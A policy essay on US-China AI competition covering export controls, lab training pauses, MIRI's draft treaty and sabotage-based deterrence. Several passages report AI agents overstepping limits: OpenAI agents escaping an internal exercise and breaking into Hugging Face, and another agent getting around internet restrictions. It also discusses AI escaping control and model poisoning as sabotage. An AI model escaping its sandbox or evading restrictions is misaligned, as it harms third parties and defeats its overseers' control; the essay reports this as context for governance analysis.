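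American policy currently makes this kind of trade harder. It allows licensed sales of H200s, even though Washington cannot take the chips back once they are sold. The November rule restricts large rentals, which Washington could cut off. But the bureau can license rentals case by case, so it could approve them for Chinese companies that declare their large training runs or accept monitoring. Chinese leaders might reject an offer that left their best companies dependent on computers an American official could turn off. They might find it more acceptable if a third government ran the data centres and the agreement specified the only grounds for cutting off service.

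Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could combine talks on export controls with the AI dialogue if Trump wanted him to. He already leads the dialogue, and the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). If the two were combined, a dispute over chips could hold up the incident channel, which both countries need regardless of trade. Negotiators could avoid this by keeping the channel separate and offering computing power only in exchange for more demanding commitments, such as notice of large training runs.

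Domestic politics may soon limit what the United States can offer China. The rule followed a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, though he returned on 23 November with Trump's help. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that Democrats are signalling they will push for stricter controls once the new Congress meets in January. If Congress writes the controls into law, Trump will not be able to relax them on his own, and Bessent will have less to offer in return for Chinese commitments.

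## Can one side slow down if the others do not?

A country that leads in AI can slow down alone for a few months and still be ahead afterwards. But if the usual estimates of the American lead over China are roughly right, the United States would probably lose that lead if it halted for a year or two.

People who oppose a unilateral slowdown usually argue that the American lead is short, that China would use the time to catch up, and that falling behind would be worse than the dangers of going fast. The first two claims are largely true, but they are better reasons to keep a pause short than to reject one. The argument depends most on the third claim, which has the least evidence.

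### The case for not slowing down

President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States must not lose its lead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*).

Trump's remarks in November were more mixed. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on the 19th, he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he spoke of his guardrails with Xi and said the United States was ahead and China second, according to a sympathetic newsletter's summary, *Transcript of Trump Press Conference After Asia Summit Trip, November 20, 2026* (2026). The remarks are compatible if he accepts safety rules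 only as long as they don't make the United States lose its lead.

Anthropic took a similar view of China in a May 2026 paper, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since become one of the most prominent advocates of slowing down.

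### Spending part of a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to reconcile racing with caution in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead and then use some of it, if necessary, to make superintelligence safe. He argued that a country with a lead of two years, rather than two months, could spend extra months on safety work at the critical moment. He also thought China would accept a deal on safety once it was clear the United States would win.

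Amodei made the same argument in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He said that if export controls put the United States two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. He admitted that the plan might not work.

The lead never grew to two years. In November 2026 Amodei said it was rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A country seven months ahead that used a quarter of its lead, as in his example, would now pause for about seven and a half weeks.

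Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead is too short to provide that much time, so most of it would have to come from slowing China as well, by agreement or otherwise. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

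The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. These aims are compatible, since stricter chip controls could slow China while American companies slowed themselves. But they are hard to combine with his third step, which would require Chinese officials to accept limits from a government openly trying to hold their country back.

### A seven-month lead and a four-month pause

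Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, the average American lead up to December 2025, and stops improving its models for four months. If the follower develops AI independently and keeps its usual pace, the lead falls to three months. Once the pause ends, both sides move at the same speed again, so the lead stays at three months.

Copying leads to a different result, but only later. Suppose a follower can only reproduce each of the leader's models seven months after the leader finishes it. When the pause begins, the follower still has seven months of models to copy, so at first it advances as fast as before. In month seven it matches the last model from before the pause. It then has nothing newer to copy for four months, because the leader finished no models during the pause.

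| Months since the pause began | Lead over an independent follower | Lead over a follower that owes half its progress to copying | Lead over a pure copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 4, when the pause ends | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 7 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 11 | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |

A leader that is copied heavily can therefore recover some or all of its lead, but its rival will be close behind for several months first. The leader could shorten that period by cutting copiers off from its existing models when the pause begins. The half-copying follower would then gain only two months during the pause, and the leader would end it still five months ahead.

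The newsletter post *America First* goes further and suggests that American companies could slow frontier AI development together and keep their lead, if foreign models depend heavily on the capabilities of publicly available American ones. The author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure how much each foreign release depends on American models. Kyle Chan does not think copying fully explains China's progress, so a cautious American government should plan for a rival that is closer to being able to advance independently.

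A company can also hold back releases without pausing development. Keeping a new model private gives copiers less to work with and takes no time away from research. However, this does little to prevent accidents inside the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal exercise.

The outcome in this example depends on the size of the lead. Most careful estimates for 2026 were between four and nine months, so a four-month pause could leave the United States anywhere from level with China to five months ahead. The example also assumes that China does not speed up. If China went 50% faster during the pause, it would make six months of progress and be only one month behind. A shortage of chips makes that difficult, though Beijing could move some chips from serving customers to research.

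Automated research might let the leader recover faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A leader moving twice as fast as its rival would regain the four lost months within four months of restarting. But the rival would need to have much less help from AI. Epoch AI's independent tests had also shown no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August.

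### Restraint in 1969, 1985 and 1991

Great powers have held back alone before. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. American planners considered germs unreliable on the battlefield, and the country had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap enough for weak states to build, so the United States had an interest in making them unacceptable. The Soviet Union seemed to respond well, and in 1971 it dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, which opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention. It then secretly broke the convention, but its germ weapons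 never allowed it to dominate the United States, because the American nuclear deterrent still worked.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, that a ban would be hard to verify, and that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

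The Soviet Union gave up nearly 19 months of testing without the United States doing the same. This slowed work on new designs, but its existing weapons still worked and it could resume testing at short notice. The pause also drew some response from Americans outside the Reagan administration. In 1986 private American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which helped show that monitoring was possible. That August the House of Representatives voted to stop nearly all American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, though it dropped the measure in October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

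In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. He also removed short-range nuclear weapons from warships and took bombers off alert. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts and another testing moratorium, this time for a year. The two sides acted without a treaty and could not inspect each other's cuts. American officials later complained that Russia had never fully accounted for its share.

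Bush was also giving up little, since the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and short-range weapons in Germany could mostly hit countries that were no longer enemies. He worried that the Soviet Union might break up and lose control of its warheads, and Gorbachev had the same reason to gather them in. The two countries' leaders had not shared such a fear in 1985.

In 1969 and 1991 the United States gave up weapons it hardly needed, and Biden and Xi's 2024 promise on nuclear launches also required little sacrifice. Frontier models are different, because American leaders believe they will decide the contest. The closest match for a pause in training is the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1985. It was temporary, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union kept everything it needed to start again. But the Soviet Union could safely stop for 19 months because each side had tens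 of thousands of warheads. A country with a seven-month lead in AI would risk losing it in a pause that long.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the first of the three premises as policy in February 2026. It had once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

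Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some work later in the year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In late September it paused the training of its most capable models again, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

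On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. The training delay, which was not a response to an accident, allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary.

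Competitors kept working during Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei had not yet announced the delay, so these releases don't show that Google refused to match it. The delay could not persuade other companies to slow down until they knew about it, and much of the six weeks had passed by the time Amodei published his essay.

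The commercial cost of the delay is also unclear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, but they had fallen below their initial price the week before, and one morning of trading is weak evidence about any customers the company lost in the spring.

These episodes show that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks and remain a leading company. They are much weaker evidence about states. OpenAI and Anthropic compete under one government, which could force both to slow down, and neither threatens the other with war. A government that falls behind may fear for its country's survival, which is a greater danger than a firm's loss of customers. No pause has yet lasted long enough to test whether a Chinese laboratory could use it to overtake.

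The American government has slowed its own companies without any matching step from Beijing. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, as Fortune (2026) reports. These measures restricted access to finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

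### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their reason was that no company or country could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view spreading among the heads of the labs.

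The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the signatories, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare for future coordination while leaving the present pace unchanged. The pauses that followed within weeks suggest that the claim that one side cannot slow down alone is too strong for short delays, though it is probably right for long ones.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research institute, examined the three claims behind the letter. It found some support for the first, that companies are close to automating AI research. For example, METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of such research tasks by 2032. The other two claims are that automation would be dangerous and that having the option to slow it down would help. IFP thought these rested more on qualitative arguments, but did not dismiss them. It also warned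 that rules enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

IFP therefore prefers a conditional plan. Experts would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. One of IFP's criteria is that a plan should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. IFP also recommends tighter chip controls and more protection against copying, to give the United States more time.

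This plan's effect on the American lead depends on what the competition is about. Moving chips to other work helps China catch up if the winner is whoever first automates AI research, but it might extend the American lead if the winner is the country that makes the best use of AI in factories, hospitals and armies. Chan's account of China's aims supports the second view. However, IFP leaves the thresholds for others to set, and companies in a close race would have good reason to argue that they had not reached them.

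### Would falling behind be worse?

The third premise compares two dangers that nobody can measure well. Suppose a pause lowers the chance that American AI causes a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and raises the chance that China gains a lasting lead from 10% to 15%. The pause is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than two and a half times as bad as the Chinese lead. If the chance of a Chinese lead rises by only one percentage point, the pause is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would be more than half as bad as that lead. A short pause that leaves the United States ahead is therefore much easier to defend than a long one, even for someone who greatly fears China.

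Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to make these irrelevant, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. This is a good objection to treating every month of lead as decisive, but it is less convincing for hacking, where even a short lead is valuable.

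Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that a country has no reason to join a race that would probably kill the winner, whatever its rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants them to stop, not just slow down a little as Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes.

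The comparison works well for a danger that falls only on the driver, but a Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would threaten Americans too, so an American halt would not remove the danger. It would still buy some time, because the American projects are ahead and would probably reach the point of danger first, and it would leave China with less to copy. The longer the halt lasted, however, the more the danger would depend on how careful the Chinese laboratories were.

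According to Diario TI, Amodei considers a halt neither viable nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first. His position is strongest if the chance of losing control of AI is modest and careful work can reduce it. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence will see little benefit in building it first with slightly better precautions. The two camps therefore disagree less about China than they seem to, and more about whether the safety problem can be solved in time.

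### Precautions that cost little time

Many safety measures do not require a pause. A company can watch its agents more closely, isolate its test systems from the internet, report accidents and let in outside evaluators while it keeps training new models. Better protection of model weights may also preserve a lead, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without having to train it. Aschenbrenner thought poor security at American laboratories was one of the quickest ways to lose to China.

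These precautions take people away from other work. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and plans to add more than 100, including some who led work on capabilities. But a government could require such measures of all its companies without worrying much about China, as long as they were not so slow or burdensome that they amounted to a pause.

Waiting periods are a harder case. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models remain before the most dangerous stage. Waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days over six generations, and a country that started seven months ahead would still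 be ahead. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is longer than the American lead.

The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. If the older models were half as useful for research as the new one, the longer waits would delay research by six to nine months. That is still roughly the whole lead, so such a law would probably keep the United States ahead only if China waited too or had fallen further behind.

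## How could states that refuse to join be held back?

States that refuse to join an AI agreement are easiest to hold back when they need something that only members can supply. This is true of the largest training runs, because very few countries can make the chips. But autonomous weapons run on cheap parts, so limits on them depend on the consent of the armies that use them. Members can also threaten a holdout with sanctions or attack, but such threats have a poor record against states with nuclear weapons.

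### Who has to join?

A cap on the largest AI training runs needs the United States and China to join first, because their companies carry out nearly all such runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

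The countries that make AI chips and chipmaking machines would therefore have to join too. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory. Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would have to accept monitoring, because otherwise companies could move their training there. Russia, Iran and North Korea could stay outside for some years without weakening the cap much, since none of them can make these chips.

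Taiwan is an awkward case because China claims it and opposes its joining treaties as a state. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into the plants under an agreement that includes the United States. An AI version would be harder for Taiwan to accept, because MIRI's draft would give the United States and China all the monitoring data unfiltered, and China would learn a great deal about TSMC's production.

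Limits on autonomous weapons would achieve little without Russia, because its neighbours would be unlikely to give up weapons that Russia kept. Other countries could not make up for its absence by withholding parts, because the computers that guide Russian drones are cheap and easy to get.

Limits on misuse have to cover Iran, North Korea and private groups, but not all of them have to sign an agreement. A criminal gang can't join a treaty, and a North Korean promise to stop stealing cryptocurrency would be worth little. The agreement would have to work through the countries whose companies publish or sell the strongest models. UN Security Council resolution 1540, of 2004, works in a similar way by requiring every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. Such laws are much less useful against hackers who work for their own government.

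| Agreement | Whose consent it needs | How members could restrain outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | The United States, China, chip-making countries, hosts of large data centres | Withhold chips, chipmaking machines and large rentals |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China and other armies that use such drones | Refuse to trade in finished weapons, with little effect on states that build their own |
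| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Each nuclear-armed state | Almost no means except persuasion |
| Controls on misuse | Countries whose companies publish or sell strong models | Keep the strongest models from them and improve defences |

### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft sets out the strictest version of the approach in the table's first row. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the coalition and appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work.

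| Computation in the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

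The ban would start below the amount of computing power used to train some models that were already public when MIRI wrote the draft, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). People could keep using these models but not substantially retrain them.

Each member would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site, and give the technical body a register of serial numbers and locations. Members would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Monitors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

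The draft would also ban research on better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or trainable with much less computation. MIRI relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in five years would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

States outside the coalition could not normally buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They would need the technical body's authorisation to buy other chips made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer, including the processors in modern phones. They could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, but the coalition could withdraw that access. MIRI hopes that access to chips would persuade most countries to join. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal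 to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Leaving the agreement would be nearly as hard as staying out of it. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. MIRI mentions a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips.

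### Could the draft work?

MIRI admits that governments do not yet have the political will for its plan and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration and confidential reports on powerful systems. It also concedes that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. It estimates that 100 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about four months. (The ten months given earlier for such a run assumed slower, 16-bit arithmetic.) North Korea could afford a cluster of that size. At $30,000 a chip, the $1.5 billion its hackers stole from Bybit would pay for 50,000 H100s, though it would still need to find someone willing to sell them.

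One hidden run of that size should not be catastrophic, because MIRI set the limit below the level it considers dangerous. The risk would grow as methods improved, so the research ban is essential, but it is also the weakest part of the plan. MIRI counts roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, few enough to interview and track, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A handful of them with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. American courts have also never decided whether the government can declare a private researcher's own discovery secret.

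NIPP, an American institute sceptical of arms control, rejects the idea of treating AI like missiles that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. NIPP also argues that China is behind and gains by slowing everyone else while speeding up itself. MIRI's draft partly avoids the first objection by counting chips and computation. The second objection is a good reason for American officials to insist on strong verification, but a cap would slow China too if China complied.

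The draft would also concentrate a great deal of power in two governments. The two council members could amend the treaty between themselves, and the other parties would have to accept the result. Surprise inspections and rulings on whether an attack on another country was justified would both require the council's consensus, so either member could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. MIRI argues that these two countries will dominate any AI agreement anyway, and that a small council can act fast. India or Brazil might reasonably answer that this dominance is a reason to give the others more protection.

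The greatest danger is war. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so a country could become a target just by repeating the training of Kimi K2.5. Members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but a holdout would not have promised this. MIRI appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is very different from an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far the right covers threats that have yet to materialise.

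MIRI answers that states already make such threats and that stating them openly would make miscalculation less likely. Openness probably does reduce miscalculation about the threat itself, but it doesn't make the threat believable against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rival governments will restrain each other by force even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect states to see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival and to sabotage it. A government that expected sabotage would be less likely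 to make such a bid.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to "model poisoning" (tampering with a model so that it malfunctions) and then to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. They think a standoff of this kind may arise by default. It would depend on stopping a project in time, because retaliation, which nuclear deterrence relies on, would come too late.

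According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the threat of attack can deter states from building smarter-than-human AI only if there is a level of progress that rivals can "monitor for and interdict" before anyone builds it. Rivals must therefore be able to see an AI project, agree roughly on what would provoke an attack, attack it successfully, and keep the resulting conflict from spreading.

### Seeing the project

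*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that governments will often misjudge a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for example, American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much, as DeepSeek's success with limited hardware suggested in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report, or happen in one of many scattered laboratories. The spying could also look like an attempt to steal the technology.

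Even quite good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has such a project, and that American agencies would detect it 90% of the time if it existed but raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it didn't. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, so about two out of three attacks based on such alarms would hit something harmless.

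Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the problem through inspections and regular talks. I think they are right about the race, but their reply doesn't fully answer Arnold, because a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects will find it harder to wait for better evidence.

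### Drawing the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own instead of assisting human researchers as they do today. David Abecassis, one of the four writers of MIRI's draft treaty, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this would take months to years, and that states could choose an earlier line if necessary.

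They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company automates its research gradually and internally. METR found that AI help had nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improved, but this did not mean that recursion had begun. A company could also keep a few people approving the machines' decisions and claim that it had never crossed the line.

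### Would sabotage work?

AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to huge, hot data centres that are hard to bury, weak security at most laboratories, and fragile supply chains. But this vulnerability may not deter governments from pursuing AI projects. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a government loses much the same thing by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged.

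In the earlier game with a huge prize, joint restraint is worth 4 and winning alone is worth 50. If a sabotaged state ends up back at 4, minus 1 for the wasted effort, sabotage has to succeed about 98% of the time to make racing worse than restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. But slowing a determined rival achieves much less than deterring one.

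History also suggests that sabotage delays a programme but seldom ends it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger secret programme.

All these targets belonged to states without nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in October 1964, and sounded out Moscow, but decided against it. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on the same programme, but the Soviet Union never attacked. Governments have so far been reluctant to bomb a great power's most important projects, even when they badly wanted to stop them.

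### Keeping the conflict small

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. Rival states could each sincerely make this claim about the other, which can make a crisis worse. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked as it nears superintelligence and so feels pressure to strike first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

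Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. It may still deter states in that case, but not knowing who was responsible makes escalation harder to control. If a policy of mutual sabotage had been declared, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead disrupted training at a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have had good reason to think the United States had attacked it.

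In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient to attack. A country that could recover from an attack would have less need to strike first, and its rivals would gain less by attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence by sabotage requires the projects to stay vulnerable. Resilience seems the safer choice for ordinary data centres, since Iran's drones have already hit several in the Gulf. But it would weaken MAIM and make the last resort in MIRI's draft less effective.

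### What sanctions did to North Korea

North Korea is a hard test of milder pressure such as sanctions. The Security Council first imposed sanctions after the country's nuclear test in October 2006. In 2016 and 2017 it banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. China and Russia voted for these measures. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80% in 2018.

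The sanctions hurt North Korea enough to give the United States leverage. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the main sanctions ended. Trump considered the offer too small, and the talks failed. North Korea kept its weapons and built more, and by 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads. MIRI itself cites North Korea as a case in which the consequences of leaving a treaty were not severe enough.

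Enforcement then weakened because the great powers fell out. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions after North Korean missile tests. A UN panel of experts had been investigating violations since 2009, including secret transfers of oil between ships and thefts of cryptocurrency. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, although thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

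Russia had its own reason to end the investigations, since it was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions remained law, but the UN no longer had independent experts to report violations. The United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team that October. The team reported in 2025 that Russia had sent North Korea more than a million barrels of refined oil in eight months of 2024, over twice the annual limit. Russia disputes such findings, and a team drawn from one side is less likely to convince neutral governments than a UN panel would be.

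An AI coalition could fail in the same way. Its two leading members would have to agree on every major step, so a holdout that became useful to either of them would be fairly safe from harsh measures. China might protect North Korea because it wants a stable neighbour, and the United States might protect a friendly Gulf state with large data centres.

In one respect, North Korea is easier to hold back in AI than in nuclear weapons. It has its own uranium and learned to enrich it, but it cannot make advanced chips. Withholding chips can limit what North Korea does even if its leaders never change their minds, whereas economic sanctions have to hurt them enough to persuade them. A coalition that could use only one method would do better to restrict chips than to impose economic sanctions. But a few smuggled servers would still be enough for fraud and hacking.

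### Pressure on Russia

Russia is much harder to punish than North Korea because it can veto any UN sanctions against itself. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut off much of its trade. By official figures, Russia's economy shrank by little more than 1% that year and grew by about 4% in each of the next two. Military spending accounted for much of this growth, which made the economy look healthier than it was. Russia continued the war while China and India bought its oil and China supplied goods that the West no longer would.

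Russia's nuclear arsenal limits military pressure even more. NATO refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine in 2022 because that could have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. Washington did not let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024. Governments that were so careful during an invasion are unlikely to bomb a Russian data centre to stop an AI training run.

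Withholding chips is more practical. Russia's chip factories use processes that leading firms introduced about twenty years ago, so it has to import the chips for any large AI cluster. China's cooperation would be essential. Beijing has little reason to help enforce American sanctions, but it would have more reason to protect a cap that limited its own companies.

Russia might accept a cap on training without much pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A cap would stop the United States and China from pulling further ahead, while Russia would give up only training runs it cannot carry out now. Limits on autonomous weapons would appeal less to Russia, because they would restrict weapons it uses in Ukraine every day.
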